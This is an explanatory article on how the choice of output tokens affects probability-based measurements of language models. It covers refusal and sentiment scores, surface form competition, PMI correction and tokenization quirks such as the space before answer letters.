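# How the Choice of Output Tokens Shapes Measurements of Language Models

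## What a token-set score is

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next, and a chatbot writes its replies by repeatedly drawing on those predictions. Researchers who want to know what a model is disposed to do often read the probabilities directly. To estimate whether a chatbot will refuse a request, for instance, they add up the probabilities of a few words that tend to open a refusal, such as "I" or "Sorry". A token-set score is any number computed from the probabilities a model gives to tokens that a researcher has picked to stand for a behaviour or an answer.

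### From logits to text

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. Many common words are single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in one of Meta's Llama models (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Other models split the same text differently. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of tokens, and everything it writes comes from that list.

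Text enters the model as a row of tokens and passes through a stack of layers. At each token's position the model keeps a long list of numbers, its internal state, which every layer revises. A last step converts the final state into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. They can be positive or negative and have no natural scale, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

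$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The resulting probabilities, called the next-token distribution, are all positive and sum to one.

Only the differences between logits affect the output probabilities. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 1, the first token is $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable as the second. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide to experiments on model internals. A logit of 12 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with other logits.

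The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the distribution with the text "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and "your" and "that" smaller probabilities. To write, the program chooses either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, and appends it to the text. Then the model runs again on the longer text. If "all" was added, the most probable next token is "the", at 0.77. A 200-token reply takes 200 runs, but most token-set scores use only the distribution from the first run, at the point where the reply would begin.

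### The formulas

The simplest score is the summed probability of a token set $S$:

$$P_S = \sum_{t \in S} p_t$$

*Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) applies this sum to tokens such as "Sorry", "Cannot" and "I" to detect toxic prompts. The sum can be small for both toxic and harmless prompts and still differ between them by a large factor. This difference is hard to see on a plain probability scale, where 0.0001 and 0.01 both appear close to zero.

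The same crowding happens near one. Many researchers therefore convert the sum into log-odds:

$$L_S = \log \frac{P_S}{1 - P_S}$$

The score uses the natural logarithm. It is zero when the set holds exactly half the probability and positive when the set holds more. Near 0% and 100%, small changes in probability produce large changes in the score. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of a Llama model under conflicting instructions, gives the example of a token that goes from 99% to 99.9999%. The probability rises by less than one percentage point, but the token's logit has to rise by 9.22, and its log-odds rise by the same amount. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses the log-odds of a set of refusal tokens, with zero as the dividing line.

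Log-odds set the chosen tokens against everything else in the vocabulary. A logit difference sets one token against a named rival:

$$z_a - z_b = \log p_a - \log p_b = \log \frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

The middle step holds because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels. Interpretability researchers often test models on sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right continuation is "Mary". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5 between the right and the wrong name on this task. Since $e^{3.5}$ is about 33, the model gave the right name roughly 33 times the probability of the wrong one.

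Where each side has several words, a common choice is the difference in mean log-probability between a positive set $A$ and a negative set $B$:

$$D = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} \log p_i \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} \log p_j$$

The bars stand for the number of tokens in each set. This score weights every token equally, however rare it is. The alternative is to add up the probabilities within each set before taking logarithms, so the most likely tokens dominate. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), a study of where in a model refusal arises, uses this second method.

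A score that compares two sides doesn't measure how much probability falls on other tokens. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 give a logit difference of 0.69, and so do 0.002 and 0.001, although in the second case the model will almost certainly write something else. Coverage, the total probability of the counted tokens, is 0.9 in the first case and 0.003 in the second.

Some researchers score whole phrases. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it, so it shrinks as the phrase grows. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds up the probabilities of stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" and the Swahili "Samahani", and warns that the total favours short phrases. To correct for this, it also uses a second score, which divides the log-probability of the best-scoring phrase by that phrase's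 length in tokens.

### Refusals, moods and answer letters

Refusal looks like the most natural use for the shortcut, because chatbots refuse in stereotyped language. In their paper on *SDialog*, a toolkit for building and studying conversational agents, Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025) collected the first-token probabilities of Llama-3 8B Instruct on harmful and harmless requests. On the harmful ones, "I" had an average probability of 0.95, because of replies such as "I cannot assist with that request". On the harmless ones, the highest average was 0.26, for "Here". Other studies use more tokens. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* compares eight refusal tokens, including "Sorry", "cannot" and "unable", with eight that suggest compliance, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Step".

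Sentiment scores compare the log-probabilities a model gives to two lists of words. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, gave three small models sentences like "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", each with a version reporting a rejection and a neutral version about an email. The score was the mean log-probability of words like "congratulations", "happy" and "thrilled" minus that of words like "okay", "noted" and "sorry". The score differed from the neutral version's in the expected direction for 79% to 95% of the prompts, depending on the model and on whether the news was good or bad. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with eight positive words, such as "good" and "lovely", and eight negative ones, such as "awful" and "boring".

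When the options in a multiple-choice question are labeled with letters, a model's answer can be scored by comparing the probabilities of single tokens. Jurafsky and Martin give an example prompt that asks whether a review is positive or negative, lists the choices as (P) and (N), and ends with an open parenthesis, so that the next token is very likely one of the two letters. Knowledge tests with options A to D and surveys of a model's opinions work the same way.

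A score can also use the answers' own words, but then it misses any probability the model puts on synonyms. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge themselves in water, with "puddle" and "whirlpool bath" as the choices. A model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which means nearly the same as the right answer but doesn't count towards it. High coverage limits how much synonyms can change the result. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 could all belong to synonyms of "puddle" and the right answer would still win, by 0.55 to 0.45.

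### Why researchers use these scores

A token-set score needs only one run of the model, called a forward pass, while a written answer needs a run for each token and must then be classified. Classifying the answers can take more work than generating them. For *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a study that traces refusals back to training data, researchers generated full replies to 11,000 prompts, which a language model and human reviewers labelled using a rubric of nine response types. A token-set score needs no such labelling. It also involves no random sampling, so the same model and prompt give the same score each time, apart from small rounding effects.

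The score is also useful because it is continuous. A written answer either is or isn't a refusal, but the score changes when an experiment makes refusal somewhat more likely, even if every reply stays the same. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a continuous measure crucial for exploring a model's internals, where many components each contribute a little and an all-or-nothing measure can miss most of them. They also prefer logit differences to probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

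Three techniques for studying a model's interior often use token-set scores as their measuring instrument.

Activation patching copies an internal state from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another, to find out which parts of the model carry the information that differs between the prompts. A researcher might copy a state from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" and measure how much the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome".

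A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal state during a run, without changing its weights. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a common method for computing one, which subtracts the average state over one group of examples from the average over a contrasting group. Steering can have a strong effect on average but fail, or even have the opposite effect, on particular prompts, as Braun (2026) discusses in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

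The logit lens applies the model's final step, which produces logits, to the state at an earlier layer to get a next-token distribution for that layer. The model isn't trained to have its earlier states read this way, so these distributions can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers. For this reason, *The Latin Substrate* (2026) analyzes only the last ten layers.

### One distribution, several verdicts

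A hypothetical chatbot has just received a borderline request, and we want to know whether it will refuse. Its probabilities for the first token of the reply are 0.40 for "I", 0.25 for "Sure", 0.10 for "As", 0.10 for "Here" and 0.05 for "Sorry", with the remaining 0.10 spread over all other tokens.

The same model and prompt can be scored as compliance or refusal, depending on which tokens a researcher counts as refusals. Counting only "I" gives log-odds of about −0.41, which is below the usual threshold of zero and so indicates compliance. Refusals also open with "As an AI" and "Sorry", and counting the first tokens of those openings as well raises the log-odds to about +0.20, which indicates refusal.

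| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of "I" | log(0.40 / 0.60) | −0.41 |
| Log-odds of "I", "As", "Sorry" | log(0.55 / 0.45) | +0.20 |
| Logit difference, "I" minus "Sure" | log(0.40 / 0.25) | +0.47 |
| "I", "As", "Sorry" against "Sure", "Here", summed first | log(0.55 / 0.35) | +0.45 |
| The same two sets, mean log-probability | −2.07 − (−1.84) | −0.23 |

The last two rows use the same words, but their scores have opposite signs. Averaging gives "Sorry", at 0.05, the same weight as "I", at 0.40, which lowers the refusal average. Without "Sorry" the final score would be +0.24, so adding a genuine refusal word to the refusal list has made the model look less inclined to refuse. The example is deliberately close to the threshold. With "I" at 0.95, the average Burdisso and colleagues found for harmful requests, including or omitting "Sorry" could not move the log-odds score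 across the threshold.

Which row is right depends on three questions, and the first is whether the token set captures the behaviour. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses the log-probability of the opening "I can't" as its score, and that opening begins about 88% of the refusals in the labelled replies. On a balanced sample, a randomly chosen refusal outscored a randomly chosen non-refusal 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score is a useful signal but a weak basis for judging any single prompt.

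It also matters whether the first token predicts the written answer. For example, "I" can begin either "I cannot help with that" or "I'd be glad to", and the first-token distribution doesn't show which one the model would write.

A token-set score may reflect the model's disposition or only its preference for a label. In an opinion survey, a model might choose option A because it holds the view printed there, or because it favors the letter A regardless of the text beside it. If the researcher swaps the two options and the model still answers A, the score was measuring its preference for the letter.

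## Choosing which words count

Researchers used short word lists to measure attitudes in text before anyone scored a chatbot's refusals. One common method for finding social bias was to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it, and then check how close words for women, say, lay to unpleasant words. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 such word lists from 18 widely cited papers. In one test, they applied six published lists of female words to two sets of book reviews, one of romance novels and one of history and biography. The association between women and unpleasant words was similar in both sets with some lists but differed a good deal with others.

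Some faults are obvious from the words in a list. A list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so part of any link it showed between housework and women came from those words. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt the study from its written description because the original code was not public. They again found that measured bias varied widely between lists for the same group.

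### Four ways to build a list

The quickest way to choose words is to list those that seem right. Antoniak and Mimno found that hand-picked lists are often precise but reflect the assumptions of the people who wrote them. For a chatbot, people usually assume that a word's meaning determines whether it belongs on the list. Someone listing words that mean refusal would not think of "I", although many refusals begin with it. Similarly, replies to good news may begin with "That", as in "That's wonderful", but hardly ever with "thrilled".

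Another way to choose the words is to collect replies, sort them by behaviour and count how they open. This finds words like "I" and "Here", but the list depends on the model and prompts used. Counting also favours the most common openings, so a score based only on "I can't" misses refusals that begin in other ways. Some frequent openings, such as "I", are also ambiguous.

In a vocabulary scan, the researcher runs the model on two groups of prompts, compares the probability of every token in the vocabulary, and keeps the tokens whose probabilities differ most. This requires no labelled replies and can find words that a person would overlook, along with odd fragments and alternative spellings. But it also picks up tokens related to any other difference between the groups. Antoniak and Mimno ran a comparable ranking on New York Times articles from the spring of 2016, ordering the vocabulary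 along a line computed from pairs such as "man" and "woman". The masculine end included "his" and "himself", but also "baseball", "pitching" and "syndergaard", the surname of a New York Mets pitcher. Other irrelevant tokens appear by chance. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a test with a 1% false-positive rate selects about 1,000 tokens unrelated to the behaviour, so the researcher needs to check the selected tokens on new prompts.

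The last common method is to start from a few words and add synonyms from a dictionary, a sentiment lexicon or another language model. Published lexicons have already been checked, though often on a different kind of text. Synonyms can mislead when context changes what a word conveys. A thesaurus might list "fine" beside "excellent", yet Venkatesh counts "fine" as a negative word, presumably because it is an unenthusiastic reply to someone who has just got into a PhD program. A dictionary also doesn't show which words a model uses.

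The methods fail in different ways, so researchers can use each to check the others. A scan can find candidate words, a sample of replies can show how the model uses them, and a person can remove irrelevant ones, such as the names of baseball players.

### Surface form competition

Synonyms left off the list take probability away from the words on it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this effect its name. A surface form is one particular way of wording something. The probabilities of all possible wordings add up to one, so any probability a model gives to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath".

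One example is the question of which nation in North America is the most populous. Given the options "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, assigns the higher probability to "USA", the correct answer. If the first option reads "U.S. of A." instead, "Canada" gets the higher probability, because people seldom write "U.S. of A.", even though the model's knowledge of populations is the same in both cases.

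To isolate the competition between wordings, Holtzman and colleagues used questions about cause and effect. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20. The second wording was therefore about 55 times less probable, although it is just as good a reason for a bar to close. They then reversed the items, so that the model scored one fixed sentence about the bar closing after each possible cause. That sentence had a log-probability of about −12 with either time, because the different wordings were no longer competing for probability.

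The problem persists in models newer than GPT-3. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models at Meta, one on English web text and the other on a Spanish translation of the same documents, so both should have learned roughly the same things. But on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, standard scoring put the larger English model 3.4 percentage points ahead of its Spanish counterpart. The gap fell to 0.4 points when the researchers had another language model write up to five paraphrases of each answer option and scored every option by its most probable wording. Gaps also shrank when both models were English and one had learned from text translated into Spanish and back, so language alone cannot explain them.

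Their method paraphrases every option, including the wrong ones. Paraphrasing only the correct answers raised accuracy on a set of science questions by about 8 to 14 points, depending on the model's size, while paraphrasing only the wrong answers lowered it by about 12 or 13. Someone who searches thoroughly for refusal words but adds "Sure" and "Here" as an afterthought risks the same kind of distortion.

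Comparing one word with one word can make a model appear to prefer one answer when it gives both answers the same total probability. Suppose the training data contains true and false statements equally often, but the true statement always has the same wording and the false one has five equally common wordings. A model that matches those frequencies gives the true wording a probability of 0.5 and each false wording 0.1. The true wording is then five times as likely as the false one in every pairwise comparison, although each side has half the total probability. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) therefore uses the correct answer's share of the total probability over all listed forms as its main measure, and pairwise accuracy as a secondary one.

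### How much omitted words can matter

No list of synonyms is ever complete, but it's possible to limit how much damage the missing ones could do. Wiegreffe and colleagues put this in mathematical form. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the listed answers and $x$ the prompt. For each listed answer $\ell$, let $G_\ell$ be the set of all wordings with the same meaning, including $\ell$ itself. The amount of surface form competition is the probability on all the unlisted synonyms:

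$$\mathrm{SFC} = \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \big( P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \big)$$

Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody has the full sets of synonyms. The probability on the listed answers is easy to compute, however:

$$C = \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} P(\ell \mid x)$$

Wiegreffe and colleagues call $C$ the probability mass on answer choices. It is the coverage of the list. Unlisted synonyms can hold at most what the listed answers leave over, so

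$$0 \le \mathrm{SFC} \le 1 - C$$

In the worst case, all of that remainder belongs to the runner-up. Even then, the top answer keeps its place if the remainder is smaller than its lead:

$$1 - C < P(\text{top}) - P(\text{second})$$

In the previous section's bath example, the lead was 0.20 and the remainder 0.10, so the condition held.

Now suppose "puddle" has 0.30 and "whirlpool bath" 0.20, with 0.50 elsewhere. The lead is 0.10, far less than the remainder. If "bathtub" holds 0.25, the idea of a bath has 0.45 in total and should beat "puddle", but a score based only on the listed words favors "puddle". The missing half may instead be on "I don't know" and similar replies, in which case "puddle" should win. When the lead is smaller than the remainder, the listed words can't settle which answer should win, and someone has to check where the remaining probability went. *Calibrating Semantic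 Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) groups wordings with the same meaning and reports the probability outside the groups as "unexpressed mass".

The same inequality works for two token sets if the score adds up the probabilities within each set. The hypothetical chatbot from the previous section gave a total probability of 0.55 to the refusal words "I", "As" and "Sorry", 0.35 to the compliance words "Sure" and "Here", and 0.10 to everything else. Refusal leads by 0.20, which is more than the remaining 0.10, so adding omitted words to either set could not change the result from refusal to compliance.

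That protection covers words the researcher left out, but not words the researcher wrongly included. If half of the probability on "I" leads to replies like "I'd be glad to help", then 0.20 has to move from refusal to compliance, and the true totals are 0.35 for refusal and 0.55 for compliance.

The inequality also does not apply to averages of log-probabilities, which a single rare word can change substantially. Adding "Regrettably", which has a probability of 0.00001, to the refusal list barely changes the summed score but lowers the averaged score from −0.23 to −2.59.

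### Coverage and accuracy

High coverage often shows only that the answer options were in the prompt, not that the model understood the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models from the GPT-3 period on three sets of multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, showing the answer options without the question raised average coverage from about 0% to 67%, while accuracy rose from 24% to 30% (guessing would give 25%). Adding the question raised coverage by only about 3 more points but accuracy by about 12.

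Prompts with higher coverage also gave better accuracy in some models but not in others. For FLAN-T5, a Google model trained to follow instructions, accuracy rose with coverage on all three question sets, with a rank correlation of 1.00. For OPT 30B, a Meta model trained only to predict text, the correlations were negative, from −0.42 to −0.91. It was most accurate when the prompt contained only the question, which gave the lowest coverage. For davinci, the largest basic GPT-3 model, the correlation was 0.78 on science questions and −0.62 on commonsense ones.

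So a researcher who rewrites a prompt until coverage is high may also have changed the model's behaviour. Measuring coverage is still useful because it shows how much the score leaves out. When instruction-trained models saw the options and two solved examples, unlisted synonyms could have affected at most 5% of the answers. But high coverage doesn't mean that the model is answering well.

### Correcting for a word's prior probability

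Another response to surface form competition leaves the list alone and changes the score. Some words are rare whatever the question, so Holtzman and colleagues proposed measuring how much the question raises each answer's probability:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_0)}$$

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. Here $y$ is an answer, $x$ is the full question, and $x_0$ is a short lead-in without the question, such as "the answer is:". The denominator is the answer's prior probability.

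Suppose "puddle" has a probability of 0.02 after the question about submerging oneself and 0.01 after the lead-in alone, while "whirlpool bath" has probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001. After the question, "puddle" is 20 times as likely as "whirlpool bath". But adding the question only doubles the probability of "puddle", while it multiplies that of "whirlpool bath" by 100, so "whirlpool bath" has the higher PMI.

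Holtzman and colleagues compared scoring rules on 16 test sets, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. PMI was best or tied for best on 63% to 87% of the sets, depending on model size. On OpenBookQA, a collection of elementary science questions, it raised the largest model's accuracy from 33% to 58%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the natural continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 58% to 54%, while averaging the log-probability over tokens gave 77%. The wrong endings in HellaSwag tend to be odd sentences even without the passage, so their low prior probability is good evidence against them. PMI removes this evidence because it divides by the prior probability.

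Later work has mostly decided whether to use PMI separately for each test. For *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating language models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tried four scoring rules on 15 models without instruction training. PMI was best for all 15 on OpenBookQA and for none on HellaSwag. The standard prescribes PMI for three of its ten tests, and *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies it to the same three. Researchers still use PMI alongside other rules, as in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), which also computes the sum and the mean of each option's log-probabilities.

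Whether PMI helps also depends on the prompt and the model. In experiments by Wiegreffe and colleagues, it always helped when the prompt left out the answer options, but it usually lowered accuracy for the two strongest models, both trained to follow instructions. The researchers advise showing such models lettered options and leaving the probabilities uncorrected. They also note that PMI lowers the score of an answer that suits many questions, even when it is right, because such an answer has a high prior.

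Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, found a similar decline with size. They compared scoring rules in pairs by how clearly each separated trained models from random guessing. PMI won 66% of its comparisons for models with 2 billion parameters, but 17% for the only three models with 7 billion or more. The researchers call the change suggestive.

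PMI is not a substitute for a longer list either. In the English and Spanish experiment, Janeiro and colleagues found that switching from plain probabilities to PMI narrowed the gap on an easy science test from 5.3 points to 4.4, but lowered the English model's accuracy from 71.6% to 61.2%.

### Three word lists for good and bad news

A mood score has no lettered options or natural set of answers, so it depends almost entirely on which words are on the list. Venkatesh (2026), introduced in the previous section, used such a score to make a claim about where in a model emotional content arises. The study used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion.

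The study's main quantity is the gap between the score after a piece of good or bad news and the score after its neutral version. With $A$ as the positive list and $B$ as the negative one, the gap can be rearranged as

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} \log \frac{p_i^{\text{news}}}{p_i^{\text{neutral}}} \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} \log \frac{p_j^{\text{news}}}{p_j^{\text{neutral}}}$$

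Each term has the form of PMI, with the neutral message in place of the lead-in, so a word's general rarity cancels out. But every word counts equally, including words the model would hardly ever write after either message.

The appendix repeats the measurement with two other pairs of lists. The default pair below is the one from the main experiment.

| Lists | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
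| Default | amazing, congrats, congratulations, excellent, fantastic, glad, happy, proud, thrilled, wonderful | fine, noted, okay, ordinary, received, sorry |
| Alternative 1 | awesome, brilliant, delighted, excited, great, impressive, lucky, overjoyed, pleased, superb | difficult, disappointing, regret, sadly, tough, unfortunately |
| Alternative 2 | achievement, celebrate, congratulate, deserve, earned, outstanding, remarkable, success, triumph | denied, failed, lost, missed, rejected, unfortunate |

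Five of the six default "negative" words are neutral, including "okay", "noted" and "received", which people write to acknowledge a delivery. Only the sixth, "sorry", expresses sympathy. The default score therefore contrasts enthusiasm with flat acknowledgement, and it can fall below zero even when the model's reply shows no sadness.

The alternatives use properly negative words, but the second one's negative list includes "rejected", which also appears in prompts such as "I just got rejected from my dream PhD program today." Language models tend to repeat words from their context, so some of the rise in "rejected" may come from copying.

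The mean gaps came out as follows.

| Model and news | Default | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, good | +2.74 | +2.41 | +3.01 |
| Llama 1B, bad | −3.49 | −5.15 | −5.63 |
| Qwen 1.5B, good | +4.82 | +3.11 | +4.98 |
| Qwen 1.5B, bad | −3.96 | −9.15 | −7.68 |
| Qwen 3B, good | +6.95 | +6.25 | +8.06 |
| Qwen 3B, bad | −9.16 | −20.19 | −15.20 |

Every mean gap kept its sign across the three pairs of word lists. Since the pairs share no words, this is good evidence that these models' first-token probabilities respond to whether news is good or bad.

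The sizes were much less consistent. For bad news in the larger Qwen model, the gap was −9.16 on the default lists and −20.19 on the first alternative. These are logarithms, so the typical odds of a negative word against a positive one rose by a factor of about 9,500 on the default lists and about 590 million on the alternative. Shifts that large are possible only if some of the words have tiny probabilities after one of the messages. The paper doesn't report coverage for any of the lists, so readers can't tell how much of the models' likely replies they capture.

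For the smaller Qwen model, whether good or bad news has the stronger effect depends on the choice of word list. With the default lists, good news moves the score by 4.82 and bad news by 3.96. With the first alternative, bad news moves it almost three times as much as good news.

Venkatesh also checked whether the lists rank individual prompts alike, using rank correlations, where 1 would mean an identical order. The two alternatives agree with each other fairly well, at 0.77 to 0.87 in all six conditions, but the default agrees with them less, at 0.47 to 0.75. This would fit if the default lists measure something slightly different, and their neutral words are the most likely reason. (The text attributes the 0.47 to good news in the Llama model, but the table has it in the row for the smaller Qwen.)

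Venkatesh's central claim is that models process negative content early and positive content later. The evidence comes from activation patching, in which Venkatesh copied a layer's state from the run on the news into the run on the neutral message. For each prompt, Venkatesh found the layer where this changed the score most. On average, that layer was 53% to 66% of the way through the model for good news and 14% to 27% for bad news. The difference appeared in all three models and was very unlikely to be due to chance.

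The three-list check doesn't test this claim, because the appendix recomputes and compares the gaps but reports no patching with the alternative lists. Another appendix breaks the layer result down by subject. The result is clear in prompts about academic and personal life and weaker in those about careers. The patching analyses and the steering experiment all appear to use the default words. In the steering experiment, a "good news" steering vector raised the score on at least 92% of neutral prompts. If the default lists measure enthusiasm, the early layers may be where bad news suppresses congratulations, and a score built on "unfortunately" and "sadly" might peak at different layers.

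It is also unclear from the paper's description whether the layer with the "maximum" effect was chosen by absolute size or by signed value. The paper defines the effect as a change in the score, which good news raises and bad news lowers. Comparing absolute sizes would cause no problem, but if the calculation compared signed values, the maximum for bad news would mark a layer where copying the state had done little or nothing, and that alone could produce an early peak.

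Running the layer analysis with the other lists would take little extra compute. Each patched run already produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so one pass through the experiment could give the scores for all three pairs of lists, with both signed and absolute effects.

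## Spelling variants and the arithmetic of the score

Scoring a list of words requires a list of tokens, and one word often corresponds to several tokens. A typical vocabulary has separate tokens for "yes", "Yes", " yes" and " Yes" (the last two begin with a space), and the model gives each its own logit. If the model assigns a probability of 0.50 to " Yes" and 0.02 to "yes", a score that counts only "yes" misses nearly all of the probability assigned to that answer.

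Other words have no token of their own. Suppose a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "unfortunately" into "un" and "fortunately". The probabilities at the first position of the reply then include only "un", which could also begin "unsurprisingly". If "un" has a probability of 0.04 and "fortunately" follows it a quarter of the time, the whole word has a probability of 0.01, but measuring how often "fortunately" follows "un" takes a second run of the model.

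Many researchers avoid the second run by dropping any word that splits, so the remaining list depends on the model. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) started with about 500 nouns for people and 500 for things. They could use 450 of each with GPT-2, but only 401 and 434 with Llama 3.2. Dropping words this way also favours common ones, because tokenizers tend to keep frequent words whole.

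### The space before an answer letter

Multiple-choice prompts often end with "Answer:", after which the researcher compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. For the answer D, the next token is "D" if the prompt includes the space after the colon, and " D" if it doesn't. These are separate tokens, numbered 35 and 423 in Llama 3.1. Published studies use both conventions, and Hugging Face's evaluation tool Lighteval treats the space differently on different tests.

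*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two conventions on MMLU, using 15 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. All 15 were more accurate when the space was part of the answer token. The gains ran from 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and 13 of them were statistically significant. Four of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Accuracy with "D" | Accuracy with " D" | Calibration error with "D" | Calibration error with " D" |
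|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.3 | 58.0 | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 63.9 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3 | 82.6 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9 | 83.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct comes first under one convention and Qwen 2.5 72B under the other, so a space can change the order of models with close scores. The only other change in the ranking of the 15 models on this test is a swap between two versions of Gemma 3 4B.

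Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model gives its chosen answers a probability of 0.8 on average, about 80% of them should be right. The calibration error sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_m - \mathrm{confidence}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. Putting the space in the answer token lowered this error for 12 of the 15 models.

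The effect can be much larger on other tests. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag differed by 11.7 points between the two conventions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain on MMLU persisted when the prompt included five solved examples and when the questions were in Spanish, German, French, Hindi or Chinese. The gain shrank to half a point and was no longer significant when the model reasoned step by step before answering. There was no difference with the labels 1 to 4, because the tokenizer separates the space from the digit under either convention.

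The likely cause is that a tokenizer splits the ordinary text "Answer: D" so that the last token is " D". A prompt that ends in a bare space therefore gives the model a context that was rare in training. When the researchers put a space before each letter in the list of options, so that " D" became the matching token, the advantage of " D" on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 2.5 points to 1.4. This counts against the argument for using "D", which is that it matches the token in the usual list, where the letter starts a line, because the advantage of " D" should have grown if matching were what mattered.

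The two conventions use different prompts as well as different tokens. After a prompt that ends in a space, adding the probabilities of "D" and " D" wouldn't restore the lost accuracy, because the model would still be predicting from the less familiar text.

### Four readings of yes and no

*RAMP* (Zeng, Oiao and colleagues, 2026) tested several readings on multimodal models, which take images as well as text. It used 500 questions from POPE, a test about objects in pictures ("Is there a couch in the image?"), and 104 yes/no questions from ChartQA, a test about charts.

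Their bare reading compares the logits of lower-case "yes" and "no". The surface reading keeps the same prompt but also considers other single-token spellings, and takes the highest logit for each answer. The typed reading adds "A. yes" and "B. no" to the prompt and compares the logits of the letters. The reversed reading does the same with the options swapped. The table gives the accuracy of each reading in percent. The model names include the number of parameters, from 256 million to 3 billion.

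| Test and model | Bare | Surface | Typed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, SmolVLM-256M | 71.8 | 75.0 | 51.6 | 44.6 |
| POPE, SmolVLM-500M | 82.2 | 81.2 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| POPE, TinyLLaVA-1.1B | 82.4 | 78.4 | 66.0 | 49.8 |
| POPE, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 85.2 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| ChartQA, SmolVLM-256M | 48.1 | 50.0 | 54.8 | 48.1 |
| ChartQA, SmolVLM-500M | 52.9 | 58.7 | 54.8 | 49.0 |
| ChartQA, TinyLLaVA-1.1B | 56.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
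| ChartQA, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 70.2 | 76.9 | 72.1 | 70.2 |

Only the first two columns isolate the effect of spelling, because they share a prompt. On POPE, counting more spellings raised SmolVLM-256M's accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered TinyLLaVA's by 4.0. The extra spellings can change which answer wins. On one question where the right answer was yes, Qwen's score for lower-case "no" beat its score for lower-case "yes" by 0.23 logits. With the other spellings included, yes won by 0.16, and the model's written reply was also "Yes". For TinyLLaVA, on a picture without a chair, the extra spellings increased the wrong answer's lead from 0.16 to 1.30.

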